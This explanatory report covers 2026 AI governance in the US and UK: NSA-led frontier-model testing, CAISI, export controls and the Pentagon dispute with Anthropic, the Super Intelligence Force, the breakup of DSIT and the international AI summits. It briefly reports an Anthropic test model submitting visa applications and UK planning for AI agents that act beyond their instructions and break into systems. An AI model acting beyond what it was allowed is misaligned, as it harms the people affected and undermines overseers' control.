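First, they were to build a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA and others. None of those officials has a veto, so the order gives this decision to one person rather than a committee.

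They were also to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and help choose those partners. The order does not authorise any mandatory licence or permit for new models. It also does not specify what the government would do if a test goes badly and the company wants to proceed anyway.

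So the national security agencies prevailed on who tests, and the opponents of regulation on what a test can lead to. Commerce lost the most. The order does not mention CAISI, and a Commerce spokesperson declined to answer Axios's questions about the omission. Commerce Secretary Lutnick did slightly better. BGR noticed that the May draft had called for consulting the director of NIST, while the signed version calls for consulting the commerce secretary through that director. The order also omits the proposed centre under the Director of National Intelligence.

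People close to the fight disagreed about who won. Sean Cooksey, a BGR lobbyist and former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, thought Sacks had "won the battle" by delaying the order but "lost the war", since Trump then signed practically the same document. The main concession cut the government's access from 90 days to 30. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the order a "significant win for the military-industrial complex". *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from CSIS, a Washington think tank that works on security, concluded nearly the opposite, that technology executives could delay or approve White House policy.

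Cooksey's verdict seems to understate the opponents' success. They had won their most important point, a ban on reading a licensing scheme into the order, before anybody telephoned the president. According to Lennett, the ban was already in the May draft.

### CAISI after the order

A week after the signing, officials including Cairncross told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments until the new order was in operation, according to The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026). Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to the White House asking it to let CAISI keep working alongside the NSA and to publish as much as possible. In *CAISI Letter* (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), he points out that outside researchers and companies learn from open findings, including CAISI's reports of security flaws in the Chinese DeepSeek models.

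Despite the halt, CAISI and Britain's AISI published a joint preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, in July. They reported that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. But Khanna (2026), in *Khanna letter to Commerce on CAISI*, cited reports that CAISI had stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Under the AI Action Plan, CAISI was supposed to publish such findings "as appropriate". If the reports are right, the White House asked for this work in 2025 and let it lapse in 2026, which could have happened without a dispute between departments.

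Fall resigned in July after about three months and NIST's director became CAISI's acting head, but testing continued. By Transformer's figures, the centre has perhaps $15 million to spend this year, less than a fifth of what Watney estimates it needs.

In June, Trump also issued a memorandum on AI in the military and intelligence agencies, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026). Its 15 addressees include the secretary of state and the National Cyber Director but not the commerce secretary. It directs the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence to write standard methods for testing national security AI. A separate strategy for managing AI risk must be written by three authors, coordinated with three other departments, and reviewed by four White House officials before publication. The government now has three overlapping efforts to test AI, although they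 cover different systems: the memorandum's testing methods, CAISI's own agreements, and the classified process from the June order.

The June order led to a voluntary framework, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others agreed to at a meeting with the White House on 4 August, three days after the order's 60-day deadline. The administration does not plan to publish it. *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that only selected companies would know the details, including which models count and where the thresholds lie. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that smaller AI companies were unhappy. This is understandable, since a company without those details cannot tell whether its next model will qualify.

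### A shadow policy, case by case

Within two weeks of the administration signing an order that disclaimed any licensing scheme, Lutnick imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the company took the models down. Axios called the result "effectively" a licensing regime that could extend to other developers.

The order's disclaimer covers only its own section on frontier models and does not affect departments' powers under other laws, so there was no strict legal contradiction. The department that had just lost the dispute over testing therefore held the strongest power to stop a model.

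CAISI's evaluators had apparently tested the model days before it went offline, and Fall had reportedly been briefed on what it could do. Transformer concluded that this made little difference and attributed the outcome to a "war of influence" among people with access to the president. It cites a Politico list of seven officials who weighed in on the first response to Mythos, none of them from CAISI. Amazon had taken its safety concerns about Anthropic to Bessent, whose department does not oversee AI testing. Bessent and Wiles then pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on reopening access, while Baasch pushed for terms friendlier to the industry. Much of this comes from unnamed officials with reasons to make themselves look important, though Lutnick's letter and the withdrawal of the models are not in doubt.

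This is the best example of the "shadow AI policy" that Axios described, but there are others. The administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, considered new privacy and security standards for companies whose language models handle government information. Companies would have to accept these standards to win contracts, so a purchasing rule can partly serve as a regulation without action by Congress or a regulator.

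Case-by-case decisions also conflicted with the administration's other plans. In July 2025 Trump had created a programme to sell packages of American AI to allies, which offered faster export licences among other incentives. Dean Ball, who had advised the administration on AI, told Axios that abruptly withdrawing the best American models from all foreign use made the strategy behind that programme irrelevant. His complaint is fair, because a foreign ministry choosing a supplier would now have to consider that the US government might cut off its access.

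### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In February 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label for suppliers that could endanger military systems. Anthropic had refused to drop contract terms limiting the use of Claude for domestic mass surveillance and in fully autonomous lethal weapons, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute.

The government had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws, and the courts have since ruled differently on the two designations. In August a federal court in California found one of them to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), explained that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's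 ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*), and the ruling still stood in mid-November. Both decisions can be correct because they concern different laws, but they leave the company and its customers in a strange legal position.

Other parts of the government were meanwhile treating Anthropic as a partner, or at least as a company worth talking to. Wiles helped to reopen contact with it in the spring, after Bessent persuaded her that Mythos could threaten the financial system. The White House invited Anthropic to the August meeting. Under the framework from that meeting, the company may show its unreleased models to the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, the department that calls Anthropic a risk. Anthropic might reasonably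 wonder who else at the Pentagon will see the results.

In the June memorandum, the president adopted the Pentagon's view as policy for military and intelligence work, so the Pentagon was not simply a department acting outside White House control. The memorandum directs national security agencies to ensure that no company can disable or alter an AI system they depend on without the government's approval. They must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year. Yet by the time the memorandum was issued, the president's own chief of staff was helping to repair relations with the company that had provoked the Pentagon. Moving powers between departments would not have resolved this inconsistency, because it was within the White House.

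### The Super Intelligence Force

In late September, Trump signed an executive order replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in the government's vocabulary, and AI executives signed a voluntary accord at the White House that Trump called "morally binding". On 4 October, he announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to go with the accord.

Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the Super Intelligence Force. Clayton used to run the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock market regulator, and became intelligence director only in August. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vance and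 Bessent as members, and *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) lists the defence secretary and David Sacks. None of them is from the Commerce Department, although the full list of members may be longer.

The task force is to coordinate the federal effort, consult consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies, and report to Trump and Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Within 120 days it must set out the risks and opportunities of AI and determine what the federal government is responsible for. Strikingly, that last question was left until October 2026, after the fight over testing, the export controls and the lawsuits.

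The appointment settles, for now, the question that Commerce and the intelligence agencies fought over in May. The intelligence director had no role in the June order, but he now leads discussions of domestic technology and economic policy (DiMolfetta 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). Like Sacks, he has another demanding job.

The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter, which started the 120-day countdown to its deadline of 12 February 2027. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the members agreed to commission a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use risks, and "model control and accountability". They did not discuss new laws or rules. Clayton and Cairncross were to run a working group on the accord,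 but Cairncross has since left the government's top cyber job, and the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, is temporarily filling that job.

Michael has the most concrete assignment, which is to build a system for AI companies to report breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards) and similar problems. The task force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The task force's leaders warned companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

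They did not explain what they would do about one. The accord is voluntary, and only Congress can grant the task force statutory powers, so it relies on its members' own authority. Ferguson's commission can take companies to court over unfair or deceptive practices, the defence secretary can stop buying from them, and Vance can get the president's attention. That is more authority than most task forces have, and companies will talk to it. But each of those powers exists for another purpose and still belongs to the individual member.

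Michael's reporting system could fill a gap, because the government needs to hear about incidents before anyone can respond to them. But its location is awkward, because companies would report their failures to the department that has punished one of them more harshly than any other department has.

### Is a loose arrangement good enough?

At the accord's unveiling, Vance argued for the administration that the government prefers working with AI companies to regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). The June order blames "overly burdensome regulation" for holding back innovation and promises close cooperation with industry instead.

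The voluntary approach has practical reasons behind it as well as a dislike of rules. Congress was doing little about AI before the midterm elections, so a statute would have taken some time. Trump could move the lead on testing from a standards agency to the NSA within weeks of learning what Mythos could do. A framework with named leaders and a deadline then arrived almost on schedule, and the biggest companies joined it. They had also been giving CAISI models with the safeguards removed, which is substantial cooperation for a voluntary arrangement. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) lists further results, including agreements in May to put eight leading companies' AI on the military's classified networks. BGR, which is not a neutral observer, called the voluntary framework a workable starting point.

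Some critics say the federal approach is too weak, while others worry that it gives officials too much discretion. Senator Bernie Sanders said the June order "does almost nothing to protect Americans". Thierer worries that loosely worded voluntary schemes give officials more ways to control companies, and eventually perhaps the content their models produce. The Brennan Center pointed to the sudden controls on Anthropic as a sign that the administration might not wait for its own testing window. An arrangement with few written rules can be both too weak to protect the public and too unpredictable for companies.

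The events of 2026 support the administration's position on speed, but its critics' position on almost all the effects of not knowing who would decide. A few overnight phone calls could stop an order, officials could receive test results without changing what they did, and companies learned the government's position from a letter.

Some of these problems could be fixed without reorganisation. Trump could publish who decides whether a covered model may go ahead, how long the decision takes, and who a company can appeal to. There are good reasons to keep the NSA's tests secret, since developers could train their models to pass them and hostile governments could learn what American agencies worry about, but those reasons don't apply to the rest of the framework.

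## What did the UK gain and lose by reorganising its AI policy in 2026?

On his first day as prime minister, in July 2026, Andy Burnham abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which held most of the government's work on AI, and divided its functions among three other departments. The United States changed who led on frontier AI several times that year, but without closing or merging a department. The UK's reorganisation is the clearest recent test of structural change in AI policy, but it tests only one kind, because Burnham moved existing staff, budgets and responsibilities without giving anyone a new power over AI companies.

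### Why DSIT existed

Rishi Sunak created DSIT on 7 February 2023 from parts of the business and culture departments (DSIT, 2025). He wanted to make the UK a "science and technology superpower" by 2030. The business department had handled research and the culture department digital policy. Sunak's government founded AISI within DSIT later that year. Dunlop's comment for the Institute for Government think tank, *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, describes DSIT's creation as a rare reorganisation with a clear logic. It put related subjects together, and businesses and scientists welcomed it.

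Keir Starmer's government enlarged DSIT. In July 2024 it took three teams from the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates other departments, and merged them inside DSIT: the Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs digital services; the Central Digital and Data Office; and the Incubator for AI, which builds AI tools for government. In June 2025 Starmer also moved responsibility for the public sector's cyber security from the Cabinet Office to DSIT (Starmer, 2025, *Machinery of Government*). For DSIT's last year, one department therefore set AI strategy, tested frontier models, built AI tools for the rest of government and oversaw the public sector's cyber security.

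Dunlop accepts that DSIT struggled at first to influence other departments, and that absorbing the digital teams caused problems with recruiting senior staff. In May 2026 its top official, Emran Mian, gave MPs later delivery dates for five recommendations on the government's use of AI, blaming limited resources and restructuring, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026). Reorganisation was apparently still delaying the department's work nearly two years after the digital teams arrived.

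The technology department never had sole charge of AI policy. In January, technology secretary Liz Kendall and business secretary Peter Kyle wrote to regulators, asking each for a plan (Kendall and Kyle, 2026, *How will regulators enable safe AI-powered innovation*). Narayan later told Parliament that the letter went to 19 regulators. In April, Kendall and Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, warned businesses that AI was making cyber attacks easier (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026, *AI cyber threats*). The new arrangement should therefore be compared with a department that led on most AI policy and shared the rest.

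### What moved in July 2026

The UK government announced most of the transfers in its fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes*. A minister told the House of Lords where the research funding body and the Sovereign AI Unit would go, according to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*. In September, ministers clarified that the business department also keeps part of AI policy, according to MLex's *UK govt details unfinished transfers after scrapping tech ministry* (2026).

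| Function | Before July 2026 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Overall AI strategy | DSIT | Cabinet Office |
| AI adoption across the public sector | DSIT | Cabinet Office |
| Testing frontier models (AISI) | DSIT | Cabinet Office |
| Digital services and AI tools for government (GDS) | DSIT | Culture department |
| Online safety | DSIT | Culture department |
| Science, innovation and research funding | DSIT | Business department |
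| AI growth, innovation and infrastructure | DSIT | Business department |
| Sovereign AI Unit | DSIT | Business department |
| Sponsorship of the data protection regulator, the ICO | DSIT | Not known at first |
| Political lead on AI | Technology secretary, a full cabinet member, with a junior AI minister | AI minister who attends cabinet |

Burnham set up an Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet inside the Cabinet Office, and an AI Taskforce inside that office. Lord Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser and most recently science minister, chairs the taskforce.

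The UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* sets out the reporting lines. Vallance reports directly to Burnham. The Taskforce reports to Antonia Romeo, the cabinet secretary and most senior civil servant, and to Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, who also "will lead" it. In August a director general, Ollie Ilott, was also appointed to lead it, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026).

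A chair, a minister and an official can all lead one unit if the chair advises, the minister decides and the official runs it. But Vallance can take matters to the prime minister without going through Narayan, so only Burnham could settle a serious disagreement between them.

The UK gained a specialist AI minister who attends cabinet, but lost a secretary of state who could direct a whole department in support of AI policy. The Institute of Directors (2026), which represents business leaders, "warmly" welcomed the decision to raise AI to cabinet level. Attending cabinet was a promotion for Narayan, who had been a junior minister at DSIT. But Kendall, whom Burnham dismissed, had been a full member of the cabinet with her own department, so the change in AI's political rank is less clear than the announcements suggest.

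### Why ministers did it

Ministers gave two main reasons for the reorganisation. The first was that technology is no longer a separate sector and belongs inside the departments that run the economy, culture and public services. Baroness Anderson, a Cabinet Office minister, told the Lords that this would make government "more coherent, agile and effective", as quoted in City AM's *‘Phenomenal waste of time’: Burnham slammed over plans to dismantle tech department*. The second reason came from Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, who argued that putting research alongside business and trade would help turn British discoveries into products.

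The other reason was urgency. The government wanted a strong unit close to the prime minister, modelled on the Covid-19 Vaccines Taskforce, to push departments into using AI. Vallance is best known for his part in that effort.

Spreading technology across departments and pulling AI into the centre are nearly opposite approaches. They fit together if the centre sets the direction and departments do the work, but then the centre must be able to get departments with other priorities to act. Dunlop points out that GDS struggled to do this when it was in the Cabinet Office. The comparison with the vaccine task force is a bit generous, because that task force had a specific product to obtain. The AI Taskforce's announced remit was to transform public services and spread growth across the country, which is much harder to finish or measure. The remit did not mention the risks of AI, although AISI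 was moving into the same office.

In a less flattering account of the reorganisation's origins, City AM cited people familiar with the discussions as saying the idea came from the Cabinet Office. Ben Johnson, a former DSIT adviser, told the paper that officials at the centre had been "a bit annoyed" about losing their digital teams in 2024. Number 10 and DSIT declined to comment. This account explains the transfer of AI strategy and AISI better than it explains the whole plan, because GDS, one of those teams, went to the culture department instead of returning to the Cabinet Office.

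### A second upheaval

Dunlop calls the abolition a mistake. Her most concrete objection is about GDS, which includes the Incubator for AI. Narayan's responsibilities lie in the Cabinet Office and the business department, and GDS is in neither.

Suppose the Taskforce wants every jobcentre to have an AI assistant by next summer. The Cabinet Office sets the goal, the work and pensions department runs the jobcentres, and the engineers who might build the assistant answer to the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy. Before July, one department was responsible for both the goal and the engineers. Now the Taskforce has to ask Nandy for help, though she may be glad to give it.

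Johnson's objection about lost focus is more of a prediction. DSIT could look at AI alongside other new technologies, computing infrastructure and the government's digital plans, but now three departments with wider briefs have to work out their roles. She expects science and AI to get little attention in a business department that also handles steel and workers' rights. A good minister could prevent this. Dom Hallas of the Startup Coalition, a lobby group that opposed abolishing DSIT, thought Narayan was the person most likely to make up for it.

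The least speculative objection is the disruption caused by moving teams twice. Some of these teams had joined DSIT in 2023 and others in 2024, and in Dunlop's view the department was only just becoming established. She argues that if Burnham doubted it had enough influence, he could have backed it. Lionel Tarassenko, an independent member of the House of Lords, put the delay at 12 months, which he called "equivalent to three generations of frontier AI models". He had no particular evidence for that figure, but even six months would be a long time in this field.

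Ministerial continuity may limit the disruption. Nearly all the ministers in the enlarged business department came from DSIT or the old business department, according to the Institute for Government's *Six things we learned from Andy Burnham's government formation*. Officials, who do most of the detailed work, face most of the disruption. Times Higher Education's *Editor's note* (2026) argues that creating and scrapping DSIT wasted valuable time, but that ministers' ability and influence matter more than their department's name. DSIT's early struggles support the latter point, since a dedicated department did not automatically get its way.

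### One department fewer

People who work on online safety had reason to like the change. In *Burnham’s Opportunity to Rethink Information Resilience*, Sophie Williams-Dunning, Andy Pryce and Jamie MacColl of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence and security think tank, count seven departments responsible for online safety and information threats, such as foreign disinformation campaigns. Abolishing DSIT removed one of the seven.

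If a policy needed every department's consent and each was 95% likely to give it, going from seven departments to six would raise the chance of success from about 70% to 74%. RUSI's case depends more on which department disappeared than on the reduction in number.

DSIT had to attract investment from large technology companies and also confront them over dangers on their platforms. The three analysts write that, in practice, it often put investment first. The culture department has less of a stake in where these companies build data centres, so it may find it easier to demand their data or criticise their design choices.

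The new arrangement also reunites oversight of traditional and online media. The culture department originally developed the Online Safety Act, the UK's main law on harmful content online. By the time the Act passed in October 2023, DSIT had taken over online safety, but the culture department still handled traditional media. Ofcom regulates both, and the analysts describe slow enforcement and confusion about which minister was responsible. The July transfer repairs a split caused by the creation of DSIT, which shows that merging departments can create new boundaries as well as remove old ones.

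RUSI's support has limits. Its analysts think gaps in the Act matter as much as who is responsible for it, and they mention doubts about the culture department's influence in Whitehall. They also want a new unit to detect and respond to information threats, because the Home Office handles domestic threats and the Foreign Office handles foreign ones, even though the campaigns don't divide that way.

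The Institute for Government and RUSI can both be right. The reorganisation separated GDS from the people who set AI strategy, but it brought online safety together with media regulation. However, the conflict of interest that RUSI found in DSIT remains in AI policy. Narayan is a minister in both the Cabinet Office, where AISI looks for dangers in companies' models, and the business department, where officials want those companies to invest.

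### Who speaks, and who decides

Two weeks after the announcement, ministers had not published their portfolios or confirmed where DSIT's teams would go, although the press had already reported a list. *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup* (Markson, 2026) describes a letter from Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, to the three secretaries of state. Onwurah saw merit in embedding technology across government but feared that urgent matters would slip. She cited the Hugging Face incident as an example of a matter that needed a minister to answer for it.

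She asked for a reply by 21 August, but the ministers' letter is dated 8 September, according to UK Parliament's *Machinery of government changes* (2026). They admitted that a small number of policy areas and corporate functions had still not been assigned to a department more than seven weeks after DSIT was abolished, and expected to settle these by the end of the month. Privacy Laws & Business' *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister appointed* had already pointed out in July that nobody knew which department would sponsor the ICO. By contrast, the government announced immediately where AISI would go.

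Narayan is fairly clearly the government's main speaker on AI regulation. In September Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, wrote to him about its approach. Narayan replied on Cabinet Office paper. He said he had not sent his cabinet colleagues a letter on AI regulation the previous week but had published an article in *The Times*, which he enclosed as a statement of the government's approach. Burnham speaks on the international side and has promised to develop a "new global code" through Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. Nandy leads on harm to people online.

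The policy itself is less clear. At the Labour Party conference, Narayan said that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, AI that could outmatch human control. He argued that the country lacks the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law makes it illegal to train a frontier language model there. He saw no reason to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, who thought Narayan was overstating the law. A developer may train on material that it owns or has licensed, and one that uses other people's work without permission mostly risks a civil lawsuit. Buyers is surely right that this is some way short of a ban.

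By 12 October the tone had changed. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech at Imperial College London, Narayan (2026) promised to "legislate wherever necessary". He recalled that Britain's early factory laws had achieved little until 1833, when the government appointed four inspectors to enforce them. This was a good argument for expert institutions, but AISI, unlike the inspectors, has no laws to enforce. A minister can consistently oppose pointless bills and support necessary ones, but companies still could not tell from the speech which bills he considered necessary. Moving Narayan to the Cabinet Office made it easier to know whom to ask about AI regulation, but it could not make the government decide its policy.

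The three departments also have one less place to settle disagreements. In September, Burnham cut the number of cabinet committees and sub-committees from 12 to seven and abolished the one on digital and technology. Cabinet committees are groups of ministers whose decisions bind the whole government, unlike those of most coordinating bodies. No remaining committee has a specific brief for science or technology, according to Research Agenda's *Science committee to go back to its old remit* (2026). Abolishing the digital and technology committee was an odd choice because Burnham's government had just spread technology policy across more departments. Disputes over AI will now go to a committee with a wider purpose or to Burnham.

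Parliament rearranged its committees to match. The business committee took on the enlarged business department, and Onwurah's committee kept only the Government Office for Science in its official remit. AISI belongs to the Cabinet Office, so it is outside both committees' formal remits. The business committee has still asked about AI, and in his September reply to Byrne, Narayan welcomed its plan to hold a hearing on trust and AI security.

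### Planning for AI agents that cause harm

An early practical problem for the new arrangement was what the government should do when AI agents act beyond their instructions and cause serious harm. In a written statement to Parliament on the day of the Imperial speech, the minister said that the government was taking the "first steps" towards a specialist capability to respond (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). His officials are developing the plans with AISI, the culture department and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ.

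The NCSC knows how to investigate a break-in, AISI understands how agents behave, and the culture department is responsible for telecoms and for GDS, which runs systems that an agent might attack. But Narayan did not name the body that would take charge during an incident. If an agent broke into a hospital's computers overnight, the NCSC could treat it as a cyber attack and might want to shut the agent out immediately, while AISI could treat it as a failure of the model and might want to watch what the agent did next. The plan needs to specify which body would make the final decision.

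Other parts of the work are done elsewhere in government. The government is considering changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers essential services such as health, energy and water, so that organisations would identify and report near misses involving AI. The security minister is responsible for a separate National Cyber Action Plan. Narayan also said that the AI Taskforce was leading the wider effort to seize AI's benefits and withstand its risks, so by October its job included dealing with risk.

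Under DSIT, staff from AISI, GDS and the online safety teams would have worked for one secretary of state, with the NCSC as the main body outside the department. The July changes added another departmental boundary to this work, but AISI is now part of the Cabinet Office, which already runs the government's response to national emergencies. Which of these matters more depends on the incident. Preparing for one takes months of cooperation, which the extra boundary makes harder, but having AISI close to the prime minister probably helps in the first few hours.

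A separate project suggests that departmental boundaries don't always prevent joint work. The Government Cyber Unit ran two pilots that used frontier AI to look for security flaws in the code of 18 departments. They found and addressed 1,352 vulnerabilities across 548 code repositories, and Narayan announced an urgent extension. The departments all wanted their flaws fixed, so nobody had to overrule anyone.

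### The evidence by the autumn

The move does not seem to have disrupted AISI's work. In October it had more than 100 technical specialists and was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Ministers had spent several weeks talking to developers and the US government to keep AISI's access to unreleased models, including at the King's gathering for AI companies at Dumfries House in Scotland. In such talks, an institute in the prime minister's office may be taken more seriously than one in DSIT was. But AISI also had access before July, and that access still depends on the companies' consent.

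The early departure of Jade Leung, the prime minister's adviser on AI, is weak evidence about the reorganisation. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) reports that she gave up that post and her job as AISI's chief technology officer at the end of September for personal reasons. She became AISI's vice-chair and the Taskforce's security adviser, and the government promised to appoint a successor "in due course". Under the July plan, the prime minister's adviser was to support the Taskforce, so the Taskforce needed a replacement for her in that role two months after it began.

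The effects on public services and growth will take much longer to appear, and Tarassenko's 12 months do not end until July 2027. Some deadlines fall sooner. In May, Mian promised MPs a framework for buying AI by September 2026, better measurement of outdated technology by the autumn, and progress on digital leadership in departments by December. If those dates slip again, the second reorganisation will be an obvious possible cause, though DSIT had already missed its original dates without being broken up.

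The cyber bill is a better test of whether authority has moved to the centre. Narayan promised to consult Parliament, technical experts and the operators of essential services on any changes. Operators may well object to reporting near misses, and the business department has reasons to listen to them. If Narayan still wants the reports, he will have to persuade other ministers, including one who heads a department where he also serves.

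## What have international AI summits left in place?

The AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in England in 2023 show what meetings can do without authority, since nobody at an international summit can overrule a government. None of the four so far has produced a binding rule. They have left some useful measures in place, but mostly ones that a single government or company could adopt without anyone else's consent.

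| Summit | What participants agreed | Who stayed out | What lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | A declaration on frontier AI risks, a scientific report, and government testing of models before release | China, from the testing agreement only | The report and the first testing institutes |
| Seoul, May 2024 | A declaration on safety, innovation and inclusivity, and safety pledges by companies | China, from the declaration | Some companies' safety frameworks, and a network of institutes |
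| Paris, February 2025 | A statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | The United States and the UK | Current AI, a fund for public-interest projects |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | A declaration on AI's benefits, with voluntary initiatives | No leading AI power | Too early to tell |

### How each host changed the subject

At Bletchley, governments including those of the United States and China acknowledged that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) describes the meeting as the start of a repeated process of building consensus, but the focus changed at later summits. The declaration from Seoul, where Britain was co-chair, covered innovation and inclusivity as well as safety. France's AI Action Summit had five workstreams, one of which combined safety with trust and security. India's AI Impact Summit concentrated on AI's effects on societies.

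The hosts had respectable reasons for looking beyond frontier risks. Most countries will use advanced AI without building it, and a meeting confined to those risks would have given many of their governments little to do. The New Delhi summit was also the first held in a developing economy, as Keating (2026) noted in *King's academics share priorities for global AI summit in India*.

Governments have not kept all their summit promises. In Seoul, they agreed to define risk thresholds next, meaning the levels of danger at which they would expect a response. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) expressed hope that later summits would make these thresholds explicit and eventually turn them into international standards, like the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Neither the Paris summit nor the New Delhi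 summit produced any thresholds.

The AI summits have no permanent secretariat. Each host runs the event with its own officials and then hands over to the next, so no one is responsible for reminding a summit what the last one promised. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026), which looks ahead to Paris, recommends a core team to carry knowledge from one summit to the next, while leaving the host considerable influence. It also recommends that advanced AI remain the central theme, or at least have its own track.

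The signatories have also changed from summit to summit. China signed at Bletchley, declined in Seoul and signed again in Paris. The United States and the UK declined to sign in Paris, where Vice President Vance warned against excessive regulation. The British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. A year later, the United States and China both endorsed the non-binding New Delhi declaration.

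### Did the companies keep their promises?

Companies made the most testable commitments at the Seoul summit. Sixteen developers signed at first, and the number later rose to 20. They promised to assess the risks of their frontier models, set thresholds above which severe risks would be intolerable, and explain what they would do if a model crossed one. In extreme cases, they would not "develop or deploy a model or system at all". They were to publish their frameworks before the Paris summit.

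After that deadline, a civil society group checked the original 16 signatories and found that six had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. Later that year, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reported that eight of the 20 signatories had not published a framework as promised, including all three Chinese signatories, MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.ai.

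Of the companies, 38% passed the first check, which graded the commitments as a whole, and 60% passed the later one, which tested only whether a framework existed. Because the later check was less strict, the higher figure doesn't show that companies improved. Even a full pass is a modest achievement, since each company chooses its own thresholds and can keep the Seoul promise by setting them high.

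The most careful scoring concerns a different set of pledges, which companies made to the White House in 2023. Wang, Huang and colleagues' *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scores all 16 signatories against a detailed rubric for the eight commitments, based on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. The study found clear disparities between the seven companies that signed first and the nine that joined later. Its method gives companies no credit for good safety work they do in private, but a promise is also of little use to outsiders if they can't check whether it was kept.

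Governments have largely not been scored this way, partly because their declarations contain so little to score. The G20 is an exception, because the G20 Research Group, an independent team at the University of Toronto, tracks how members act on their leaders' promises. Its *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report* (Raina and Batra, 2024) covers the 13 months after the leaders' 2023 meeting and includes a commitment on AI. The AI summits would benefit from similar tracking.

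### What the summits can take credit for

Brookings' *The Bletchley Park process could be a building block for global cooperation* argues that the summits were valuable more for the testing institutes that several countries set up and connected than for the declarations. These institutes can share methods and results without a treaty. The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and exchange staff, research and access to models. In May 2026 it agreed with Australia's institute to share research findings and work together on good testing practice.

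Some of these contacts have survived a lot of political change. For instance, CAISI and AISI's joint assessment of Kimi K3 came out after the White House had told CAISI to stop publishing.

The scientific report has lasted as well. Governments at Bletchley agreed to support it, and more than 90 experts worked on the first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which was followed by a second in February 2026. The report gives governments with no testing institute a common account of what AI can do and where experts disagree. The UK commissioned the first edition and, according to DSIT, AISI hosted its secretariat. The summits' closest equivalent to a permanent office was therefore a team inside one country's institute, which could start work because no other government had to approve its budget.

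It is harder to say how much of this needed a summit. Rishi Sunak's government already had a task force working on frontier AI, and it announced what is now the AI Security Institute (AISI) a few days before the Bletchley meeting. The US issued its executive order on AI at about the same time. The summit probably helped by giving both governments a deadline and an audience, since officials tend to finish work before their leader has to present it. AISI also credited the Bletchley testing agreement with "real engagement" from companies on testing before release. AISI was judging its own work, but the companies did hand over models.

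### From Dumfries House to the Liaison Committee

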